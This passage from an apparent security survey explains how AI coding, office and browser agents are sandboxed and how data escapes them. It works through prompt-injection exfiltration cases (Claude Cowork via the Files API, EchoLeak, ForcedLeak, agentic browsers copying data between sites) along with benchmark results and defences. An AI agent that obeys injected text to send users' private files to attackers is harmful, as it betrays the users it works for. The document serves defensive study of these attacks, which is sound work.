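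If an administrator enters a domain as a custom entry, the firewall also allows all its subdomains, but a full web address limits access to one host, one protocol and one folder with everything below it. A company could use a full address to allow a single project's packages without allowing the whole server. This is much safer than allowing a cloud provider's entire domain, provided that outsiders can't upload to the same folder.

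According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool. It does not cover MCP servers or the project's setup steps, and it works only inside GitHub's hosted environment. GitHub also acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall, and writes that it "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

The gap for MCP servers matters most for everyday use. A project with a strict allowlist may still connect the agent to an MCP server that can contact any host. Administrators have to check what each MCP server can reach, because the firewall's settings page doesn't show it. Claude Code's shell sandbox has a similar gap.

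### Runtimes described as offline

Even a runtime that blocks every connection may leak information if it still looks up domain names, because the lookup can reveal the requested name to a server run by the domain's owner. DNS prefetching in browsers can leak information in the same way.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS at first treated DNS lookups in the "Sandbox" mode of its Bedrock AgentCore code runtime as intended behavior and clarified its documentation. AWS later closed this route, on April 15, 2026, according to BeyondTrust (2026), the security company that had found it. OpenAI said it had already identified and fixed a similar problem in ChatGPT's code runtime, according to Salmon's *ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) dated that fix to February 20 and reported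 no evidence of malicious use.

AWS allowed lookups because the runtime needed them to reach the company's own storage service. A sandbox can meet that need by allowing lookups only of permitted names, as Chrome's Connection Allowlists do. Customers also need an accurate description of the sandbox's network access. BeyondTrust quotes an earlier AWS promise of complete isolation, but AWS now describes Sandbox mode on its *Resource management* page as giving "limited external network access to AWS services".

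### Codex on the user's own computer

Codex also runs locally, as a command-line program, an editor extension and a desktop app. Unlike Claude Code, it runs the agent's commands in a sandbox by default. The usual mode, `workspace-write`, lets commands read almost any file but write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and it blocks network access. Codex recommends a read-only mode for projects without version control, where unwanted changes are harder to undo.

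Some folders inside the project are also read-only, including those that hold its version history and Codex settings. This makes it harder for a command to loosen the rules for the next session.

When a command needs the network or has to write outside the sandbox, Codex asks the user. Users can turn on Auto-review to have a second AI agent make these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this reviewer looks for signs of data theft, destructive actions and attempts to find credentials, and Codex does not run the action if the review fails or times out. Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar reviewer, but without a sandbox by default. In Codex, the reviewer considers only requests that already need approval, such as those to leave the sandbox, and ordinary commands stay confined whatever it decides.

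Two separate settings control the local network:

| Network access | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off (default) | Off (default) | No connections |
| Off | On | No connections |
| On | Off | Direct connections to any address |
| On | On | Connections only where the proxy's rules permit |

Developers can easily choose the configuration in the third row by mistake. Someone who turns on network access to install one package, without knowing about the proxy, gives every command access to the whole internet. A safer design would start the proxy automatically whenever someone turned on the network.

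When the proxy starts, its list of allowed hosts is empty. Users can allow one exact host, a domain's subdomains or, with an asterisk, every public host. Deny rules always override allow rules. The proxy also blocks the user's own machine and private networks by default, even if an allowed hostname resolves to an address there. This is stricter than Claude Code's rule for private networks.

OpenAI describes its protection against DNS rebinding as "best-effort". The proxy checks the address a hostname resolves to before it allows a connection, but does not guarantee that the connection goes to that address. For users who may face hostile DNS servers, OpenAI recommends a lower-level network control as well.

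Web search works separately from these settings. By default, Codex searches OpenAI's index of web pages instead of fetching live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to put new instructions in front of the model. If the user gives Codex full access to the computer, search switches to live results.

### Building a network block for Windows

macOS and Linux already had tools that could enforce these limits, but OpenAI found nothing suitable on Windows. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had two choices. They could approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, or they could give Codex full access.

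Wiesen's team considered three Windows features. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but Codex may run any tool a developer uses. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine, but Codex had to work on the user's actual files, and home editions of Windows do not include the feature. Integrity labels could have restricted where Codex wrote, but they would also have opened the project folder to other low-trust programs.

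The team therefore built its own sandbox. To limit file writes, it used a restricted token, a Windows mechanism that Chrome's first sandbox also used. The token gives the agent's commands an additional identity. Windows allows a write only if both the user and that identity have permission, so OpenAI can grant the identity access to the project folder and little else.

Blocking the network was harder. The first version changed the settings that Git, package installers and other common tools read before connecting, so that their connections would fail. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection itself. Malicious code would do so on purpose, and some harmless programs would do so because their developers wrote them that way.

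Windows Firewall could enforce a real block, but it could not apply a rule to the sandbox's additional identity. A rule for a particular program was too broad, since blocking Python for the agent would have blocked it for the user too. OpenAI therefore created two Windows accounts, one for commands with network access and one for commands without it. The firewall blocks all outbound traffic from the second account, whichever program sends it.

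Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires an administrator's permission at setup, which the first version had avoided. OpenAI still offers an "unelevated" sandbox as a fallback. If the fallback's network protection still works as Wiesen described, it is much weaker than the full version's.

Windows does not normally let one user read another's personal folder, so many ordinary commands would have failed under the new sandbox accounts. OpenAI therefore gave those accounts read access to the user's folder and several system folders.

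PromptArmor notes that the desktop app can read any file on the computer even in its default permissions mode, while the cloud version can read only the code it receives at the start. Administrators can block reads of certain files, such as password stores. Without such rules, the network limit is the main safeguard against a local command sending the user's private files to a stranger.

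## Data leaving through approved addresses: Claude Cowork and two office assistants

Claude Code and the local version of Codex let commands read most of the user's files by default. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, was meant to restrict reading as well. Anthropic released it on January 12, 2026, as a research preview for Mac users on its Max plan (Willison, 2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*). Two days later, PromptArmor showed that files could still leave through an address on Cowork's allowlist. Researchers had found similar leaks in two other office assistants in 2025.

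### A virtual machine with a few folders inside

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, files and running programs. A program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the real computer, known as the host. Cowork uses the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with macOS and Windows.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's desktop. Anthropic designed the virtual machine to expose only the folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude settings. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. The virtual machine held only a session token, which had fewer rights than the user's login and could be revoked without affecting that login.

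Cowork can mount a folder (make it available inside the virtual machine) as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. These modes limit what Claude can damage, but all three let it read the folder, so none can stop a leak. Companies can limit which folders employees may mount. Cowork has to follow any link inside a folder before checking the file's location, because the link may lead to a file elsewhere on the disk.

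Anthropic chose this design because it did not expect office workers to be able to judge commands the way developers can, even a command that only finds and deletes temporary files. Its engineers concluded that the boundary for these users should be "absolute and always-on".

The first version of Cowork was also stricter than Claude Code about exceptions. Claude Code can run a command outside its sandbox, but no program in that version of Cowork could authorize this.

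### What Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine

Anthropic later changed where the parts of Cowork run:

| Part | First version | Later desktop version | Cloud version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Virtual machine | Host | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Code that Claude runs | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | The same temporary sandbox |
| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine | Host | Outside the cloud sandbox |
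| Chosen folders | Mounted in the virtual machine | Mounted in the virtual machine and open to Claude's file tools on the host | Reached through the desktop app |

The agent loop moved to the host because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Now, when this happens, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Local MCP servers moved because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, they tended to break when it was updated, and some needed a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators can turn them off.

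The virtual machine still confined the code that Claude ran after the loop moved, so Anthropic's engineers wrote that the move had minimal effect on security. But Claude's own file tools and web requests now run on the host, and for these Anthropic replaced the hypervisor's boundary with checks in its own software. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that a permission system in the application enforces their folder and network rules.

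The move to the cloud was a larger change. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic removed the option to run new Cowork tasks locally on its Pro and Max plans (Cornelißen, 2026, *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud*). Tasks already started on a user's computer could finish there. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg explained that users had disliked how the local virtual machine took up disk space, used battery power and slowed things down, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*).

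Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. When Claude needs a local file, the desktop app fetches it, but only from folders the user has connected. Anthropic's servers then process the file. In local sessions, Anthropic also received whatever Claude read, because the model ran in the cloud, but a file that only a local program handled could stay on the computer. Cornelißen points out that the change matters to people who use Cowork on folders of customer or staff data.

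### Files in someone else's account

Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to a set list of domains by default, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's programming interface (API), which Cowork cannot work without. Besides running the model, the API includes the Files API, which customers use to store files in their Anthropic accounts.

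Anthropic's engineers describe a case in which "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A malicious file in the user's folder caused Claude to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on its list of approved addresses.

PromptArmor's demonstration needed no approval from the user, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. It worked against both Anthropic's weakest model and Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable. A better model might have refused more often, but the proxy would still have allowed the upload whenever the model didn't refuse.

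Anthropic lists the case among the risks it missed, but it had apparently heard of the weakness before Cowork existed. The Decoder reports that Rehberger, who also criticised Codex's list of common dependencies, had disclosed the same weakness in Claude's chat product. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the earlier discovery to October 2025 but says it was in Claude Code. Both outlets report PromptArmor's complaint that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem without fixing it.

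PromptArmor also objected that Anthropic relied on users to protect themselves by keeping sensitive files away from Cowork. That advice is poorly suited to a product for working on office documents, and to a boundary that was supposed to need no judgement from the user. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk after the disclosure and said it would update the virtual machine.

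### An allowed domain as a grant of functions

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. After this case, its engineers suggested thinking of each entry as a "capability grant" that permits every function available at that domain. Anthropic had allowed `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could run, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

Google's 2016 study of Content Security Policy reached a similar conclusion about websites, whose allowlists often admitted a host for one script and so admitted everything else on it. In the Cowork case, it also matters whose account receives the data. A narrower address would not have distinguished the user's account from the attacker's, because both use the same file service. Codex's cloud version can limit requests to certain HTTP methods. That limit would have blocked ordinary uploads from Cowork, but also Cowork's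 requests to its model, which use the same method.

Anthropic therefore added a check on the account. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes on only requests that carry the token issued for that session, so it rejects any key an attacker supplies. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

The check had to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program, and they accept a key for the attacker's account as valid. Only the virtual machine can identify which session a request came from.

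This was a good fix for one domain. Anthropic runs both the agent and the API, so it could issue the token and recognise it later. A company that allows a file-sharing or code-hosting service would need a similar way to tell its own account from everyone else's, which a plain list of domains does not provide. The proxy's location is another limit, because an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system might be able to interfere with the proxy. The cloud version sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which code in the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass.

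### Mature parts and home-made parts

Anthropic's engineers also noted that the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had built itself, failed, while the hypervisors and two other mature tools that Anthropic uses to isolate code, gVisor and seccomp, had been dependable. They attribute the difference to the years of attacks that the mature tools had already survived.

Using mature parts reduces the amount of new code that can fail, but the vendor still has to decide what to permit and test that decision. A hypervisor can separate two operating systems, but it cannot determine which Anthropic account belongs to the user. That required a separate rule, which the first version left out. The proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad, so a better-tested program with the same rule would also have let the files through.

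Other reports do support the warning about custom parts. From October 2025 until March 2026, a flaw in Claude Code's own allowlist filter could let traffic reach unlisted hosts, according to *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team. The security company Rapid7 (2026) lists a flaw in Claude Desktop, the app that contains Cowork. The app did not check the contents of the virtual machine's disk image before starting it, so it could have run an image that another program on the same Mac had altered. Anthropic fixed the Claude Desktop flaw in a later version.

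SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes another weakness, on Windows, that could let an attacker remove Cowork's network restrictions. Anthropic replied that the report did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker would already have to be running code on the host. This objection is reasonable because such an attacker can often read the user's files without using Cowork.

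The objection does not apply to a finding the security company Accomplish AI published on July 23, 2026. Its researchers connected one folder to Cowork on a Mac, and the agent read and changed files far outside that folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that Cowork's virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only its most privileged account was supposed to use. A flaw in Linux let an ordinary session gain that account's rights.

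Linux is a mature component, but it failed here. The damage could spread because Anthropic had given the virtual machine access to the whole disk and relied on Linux to hide most of it. If Anthropic had shared only the chosen folder, the same flaw would have exposed much less.

Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million Mac users had been potentially vulnerable. According to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and released no specific patch. The next version ran in the cloud by default, which protected most users, but people who still ran Cowork locally had to secure it themselves.

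### What security teams could not see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software could not monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the EDR software from monitoring activity inside it, so the software could detect only a single hypervisor process.

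Anthropic responded by letting administrators export records of Cowork's activity, though its engineers acknowledged that reading logs afterwards is not the same as watching live. Companies can now also retrieve these records through Anthropic's Compliance API. EDR software still can't monitor activity inside Cowork's sandbox, and it can monitor even less in cloud sessions because they don't run on the company's computers.

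Anthropic's engineers warn that when an injection leads an agent to send data out through an approved address, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A security team would need to know which account received the files, and a log of domain names does not record that.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot: an approved server that fetched other addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails and files an employee can open. Its interface can display images, and loading an image can send data to the server that hosts it. Microsoft therefore used a Content Security Policy that allowed images only from approved domains.

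*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how this protection failed. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request, so private data could pass through it to a server that was not on the list. The browser enforced the policy correctly, since it contacted only Microsoft. Approving a server that will contact any other server is almost the same as approving every address. Anthropic's repaired proxy blocks certain headers to prevent the same kind of forwarding.

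An outsider could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. The attack could potentially expose everything that Copilot could read for that employee. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything.

The official vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711 (reproduced by GCVE, 2025), appeared on June 11, 2025. It lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft assumed that the harm could extend beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data as well as read it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

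Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began removing certain links and embedded images from outside content. Its patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using messages sent from outside the organisation. Those options would keep a stranger's email from reaching the model, but Copilot would also ignore some emails that employees wanted it to use.

In a general account of its defences published the next month, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it tries to design its products so that a successful prompt injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every one. Where it can, it prefers deterministic defences, which always stop a particular attack, to probabilistic ones such as classifiers, which only make success less likely. A Content Security Policy is deterministic, but it guarantees only which server the browser contacts first, and EchoLeak depended on what that server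 did next.

Microsoft also recommends limiting what Copilot can read. Administrators can label sensitive documents and stop Copilot from summarising them. This protects only the documents someone has labelled, but it works even if another approved address turns out to forward data.

### Salesforce Agentforce: an approved domain that anyone could buy

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to build agents that work with the customer records they keep in Salesforce. Agentforce also had a Content Security Policy with a list of approved domains. The security company Noma, quoted by the Salesforce news site Salesforce Ben, said one of them, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had expired and was available for purchase. Whoever bought it would have controlled an address that Agentforce could send data to.

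Roth and colleagues had found expired domains in websites' policies five years earlier. The mistake was more dangerous with an AI agent, because text from a stranger could lead the agent to look up sensitive customer information and send it to such a domain. Noma called the vulnerability ForcedLeak. It received a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

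Noma reported the problem on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce regained control of the domain. On September 8, more than two weeks before the public disclosure, it began enforcing a list called Trusted URLs. Agentforce cannot send its output to addresses that are not on the list, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

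Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting their service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. They are more likely than Salesforce to know which services their company uses. But a company can forget a domain or let it expire, so the new list needs the regular checks that the old one lacked.

Salesforce has also applied the stricter default to a newer product, Agentforce Coworker. According to *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the assistant removes web addresses from its output until an administrator approves them. The instructions use `https://docs.google.com` as an example of an address to add. Anyone can open a Google account, so the risk of approving that address depends on what the agent can do there. An agent that can only open a particular document is much safer than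 one that can create documents and share them with strangers.

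## Agents inside the browser: the same-origin policy and Chrome's origin sets

Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agentforce could leak data through addresses that their vendors had approved. An agent inside a web browser can also leak data by reading it on one website and typing it into another.

The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's content, but the agent is not a script on either site. It is part of the browser, or an extension with similar access, and it can read much of what the user can. Suppose someone uses an agent for webmail and then for a public forum:

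1. The user asks for a summary of an email. The agent reads the email in the user's logged-in account.
2. The text stays in the agent's history when the user moves to the forum and asks for a reply to a post.
3. The post contains an instruction to include details from the email. If the model obeys, the agent types them into the reply and publishes it.

No script has read another site's page, so the browser does not intervene. The user could have copied the same text by hand, and the browser can't detect that the instruction to copy it came from the forum post. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such a browser, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

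### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents in late January and early February 2026. They built small test pages on two domains, and each page named different animals that a fictional Alice liked. If an agent answered a question about one page with an animal from another, it had read both. When an agent failed a test, they tried at least three more times in new chats.

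| Agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
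| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

A "no" means only that the agent did not do something in the tests. The browser may have prevented it, or the model may have refused, in which case a better-written request might succeed. In Firefox, the limit clearly came from the browser. When the user clicked a button to summarise the page, Firefox put the outer page's text into a visible prompt and gave the model nothing else from the page.

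The researchers demonstrated a complete leak in Atlas's Agent Mode, which could read frames from other origins and fill in forms. The agent copied text from an embedded page into a form on the surrounding page, which sent the text to its server. The leak also worked in the other direction, from the surrounding page to the embedded one. The only data leaked was the researchers' own test text.

The second direction is more worrying, because an advertisement in a frame could take data from the page around it. The first direction is harder to exploit, because many sites with private data block other sites from embedding them or do not receive the user's login cookie when embedded.

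Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access needed for such a leak, but they refused the researchers' simple instructions. The researchers didn't try more sophisticated ones because they wanted to know what the browser would prevent if an injection worked. They also changed settings to let Atlas use the user's logins and to let Claude act without asking for approval of its plans, so neither was tested with its most cautious settings.

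Claude for Chrome, an extension with access to every site, had the broadest powers. It could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame and, like Atlas in Agent Mode, could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Anthropic blocks it from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned users particularly against Claude for Chrome and described Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

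Chat memory can also mix data from different sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed animals from several pages the researchers had visited earlier. A hostile page could use this to plant false information without any prompt injection. For example, an agent might recognise a fake bank site when visiting it, but later give the user the site's phone number without connecting the number to that site.

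### How the vendors responded

The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity later declined it too, and Anthropic and Firefox had not replied.

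OpenAI's reason is partly fair. The Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection, and in a separate test of whether agents followed a page's instructions, the researchers had told the agents to follow them. But the researchers' finding concerned the browser's second line of defence, which a vendor can repair before anyone breaks the first. Other researchers soon provided evidence of working injections.

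### SOPBench: how often agents carry data across

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such leaks succeed in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. Their June 2026 benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of page that hold private data, such as banking and pharmacy accounts, with five kinds where an agent might write: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most pages were synthetic, and no real user's data was at risk.

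In each run, the agent first did an ordinary task with private data on one page, then an ordinary task on a second page where the researchers had placed an injected instruction. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data specified in the instruction.

The researchers tested five browsers or research systems, running each of the 50 pairs 100 times on each of the three open-source systems and three times each on Atlas and Comet. Their figures add up to violations in 99 of 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5, 92 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100 for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Atlas and Comet runs used handwritten instructions, without the automated search for better wording that the researchers used on the open-source systems.

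In BrowserOS, an open-source browser, GPT-5.4 leaked pharmacy data to Reddit in 5% of runs and to Google Forms in 100%. Forms normally collect personal details, so the request may have seemed less suspicious there. Automated rewriting of the instruction raised the Reddit rate to 31%.

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without an attacker. They embedded a private page in another site's page and asked the agent to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box. The agent copied private data every time. The user had asked for a summary of the whole page, which makes this result less alarming. The researchers saw no leaks when the private page and the destination were separate and contained no injected text.

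They also tested five programs that detect injected text, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site.

### SOPGuard: labels that follow the data

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, gives data a label with its origin:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin.
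2. When the agent summarises or combines earlier material, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used, and gives the new text all their labels.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the action and asks the user to approve it.

The second step is necessary because a summary of a bank statement is still private even if it repeats none of the original wording. Labelling everything with every origin the agent had visited would be simpler, but it would raise many false alarms. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, SOPGuard's labels closely matched human judgements even when the data came from ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

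SOPGuard reduced violations in BrowserOS to zero on the benchmark, with no significant loss of performance on four sets of tasks. It increased running time by 2% to 6%. It also increases the cost of using the model, because the model has to work out the labels.

The zero calls for some caution because transfers the user approves do not count as violations. The protection therefore depends on people reading the warnings, and Anthropic found that people approve most prompts. The labels also depend on a model that hostile text can influence. When the researchers wrote injections to mislead the labelling, a few more attacks succeeded, though finding those attacks took many more attempts.

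### Trail of Bits' trust zones

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a security company's account from January 2026, describes tests of several browsers that it does not name, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It divides the system into four trust zones:

| Zone | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Chat context | The conversation and the agent's working history |
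| Third-party servers | The model, if another company runs it |
| Browsing origins | The websites the user visits, each with its own private data |
| External network | The rest of the internet, including attackers' sites and files |

An attacker can steal data from a logged-in account if text can move from the external network into the chat, private data can move from a browsing origin into the chat, and data can move from the chat back out. The browsers allowed all three. They automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests, much as older browsers did with forged requests from hostile pages. Data could also move from the chat into the user's browsing. In one test, an agent silently logged the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might then have entered private information.

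As a quick remedy, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's web tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data. This prevents most of the unwanted transfers, but the agent cannot use the user's logged-in accounts, and access to those accounts is one of the main reasons to have a browser agent. Users could log in again for particular tasks.

Its long-term recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to the chat. The browser would keep a list of the origins of every page and file the agent had loaded:

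- With no origins on the list, the agent can make requests freely.
- With one origin, it can contact only that origin.
- With more than one, it can make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

This rule is easy to enforce and does not depend on recognising an injection, but it would prevent much of what people want from these agents. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of comparing prices on different airline and hotel websites. Under the rule, once the agent had read the first airline's page, it could not open the second's in the same chat.

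### Chrome's design

Google wanted its agent to work across sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, set out the design in December 2025, before the agent's public launch. Parker's example is a task that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Chrome would handle it as follows:

1. A planning model proposes the origins it needs. A separate gating function, which never sees page content, decides which of them are relevant to the task.
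2. Chrome keeps two sets of approved origins. The agent can read the origins in the first. It can also click and type on those in the second. The recipe site would need only reading, while the shop would need both.
3. Chrome withholds content from other origins, such as an advertisement in a frame on the recipe page, so an injection there never reaches the model.
4. The planning model proposes an action. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, and vetoes the action if it does not serve the user's goal. The planner can then try something else, or return control to the user if it keeps failing.
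5. If the agent wants to open a page on a new origin, a version of the critic checks whether the site is relevant. A fixed rule also limits addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because the model could otherwise put private data into an address.
6. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent should also pause before purchases, messages and other important actions.

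A classifier also checks each page for prompt injection while the agent works.

Chrome's origin sets adapt Site Isolation, which keeps different websites in separate processes, to an agent that has to combine information from several sites. A hijacked agent could not open the user's email during a shopping task unless the gating function or the critic had accepted the email site. Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the critic may have to evaluate an action without information about why it was necessary.

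The sets do not separate the approved sites from each other. If a task involves both an email account and a public forum, the agent may read from one and write to the other, and only the critic or the user can stop it from copying the wrong message. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also noted that Google had not explained how the gating function determines what is relevant or how well it withstands hostile input.

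### What Google has released since

Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the set of origins where the agent could both read and act, so approving a recipe site for reading also let the agent click and type there. Google expected to adjust the rules after seeing how they affected real tasks.

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on January 28, 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome at about that time and found that Gemini could read frames from other origins. This suggests that Chrome did not yet always withhold unrelated frames, although the gating function could have classified their test frames as relevant.

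*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported in April that Google was adjusting the defences based on real use and had built more sets of test attacks. Chromium's code contains switches for checking navigation to new origins, including a mode that requests a decision from a server but only records the response. The switches show that Google has built this check, but not which users have it.

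*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) gave a fuller account in August. Chrome now has the critic, restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task and requires approval for important actions. It also marks entries in the user's browsing history for pages that the agent opened in the background. Berschadski does not mention a separate set of read-only origins, so it is unclear whether Chrome still uses a single set, as in the first version.

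Meanwhile, Google has given its agents more access. In July it connected another agent, Gemini Spark, to Chrome, where Spark can use the user's logged-in accounts and saved credentials with permission, according to *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026). By October auto browse had reached subscribers in India on desktop and Android, according to *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala). Both products require approval for sensitive actions.

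Attackers can also reach an agent through browser extensions. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw that exposed Gemini in Chrome to attacks from extensions, and Google fixed it in early January. In July, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a similar weakness in Anthropic's extension that could affect users' Gmail and calendars. Researchers said they had alerted Anthropic several times. In August, Anthropic took the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, out of beta for all paid plans (GadgetBond, *Claude in Chrome is out of beta*, 2026).

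### Policies on requests instead of clicks

Chrome's origin sets treat a website as a single unit, but an agent may need permission to do one thing on a site and not another. Such a rule is hard to write for clicks, because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on what the page displays. Blocking the command that opens an address is also not enough to keep an agent off a site. When researchers stopped an agent from going directly to a site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

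*ceLLMate*, the research sandbox for browser agents, therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. However the agent makes a purchase, the browser eventually has to send the shop a request to place the order. The system works in four steps:

1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The site or another trusted party also writes policies that permit, forbid or limit these actions.
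2. The user describes a task. A model chooses the sites and the narrowest set of policies the task needs. It sees only the user's request and the prepared policies, so text on a web page cannot influence the choice.
3. The user reviews the policies and can change them, for example by lowering a spending limit.
4. A browser extension checks each request against the approved policies and blocks those they do not permit.

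Policies can also count actions. Without this, an agent limited to orders under $50 could place two orders for $49.

The researchers tested the system on GitLab, a site for managing code, with two simple tasks, commenting on a bug report and voting for it. To simulate an attacker who already controlled the agent, they wrote scripts that directly carried out 12 malicious actions, such as creating an access token or deleting a project, rather than relying on injections to fool a model. The extension blocked all 12.

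This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules, but it doesn't show how many real attacks the rules would stop, because all 12 attacks needed actions that the policies excluded. If a task includes permission to comment, a hijacked agent can put private data in a comment, because *ceLLMate* does not track where the text came from.

Three models from 2025 chose exactly the right policies for 201 to 207 of 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks. They were less reliable at filling in limits, such as a maximum price. On shopping tasks, they got both the policies and the limits right 81% to 97% of the time. Some errors made policies too strict, and others gave the agent more access than it needed.

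The extension used about 25 MB of memory. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it and between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the length of the sitemap. Generating the model's next action usually takes longer than the added delay, so users would hardly notice it.

Websites would have to do most of the work, because each would need its own list of functions and would have to update it when the site changed. The researchers wrote GitLab's list of 51 functions by hand. They compare this to writing a Content Security Policy, and few sites managed to write a strict one. Actions missing from a list get no extra protection. The system also doesn't check messages sent over WebSockets, and the prototype assumes that no hostile extension is interfering with requests.

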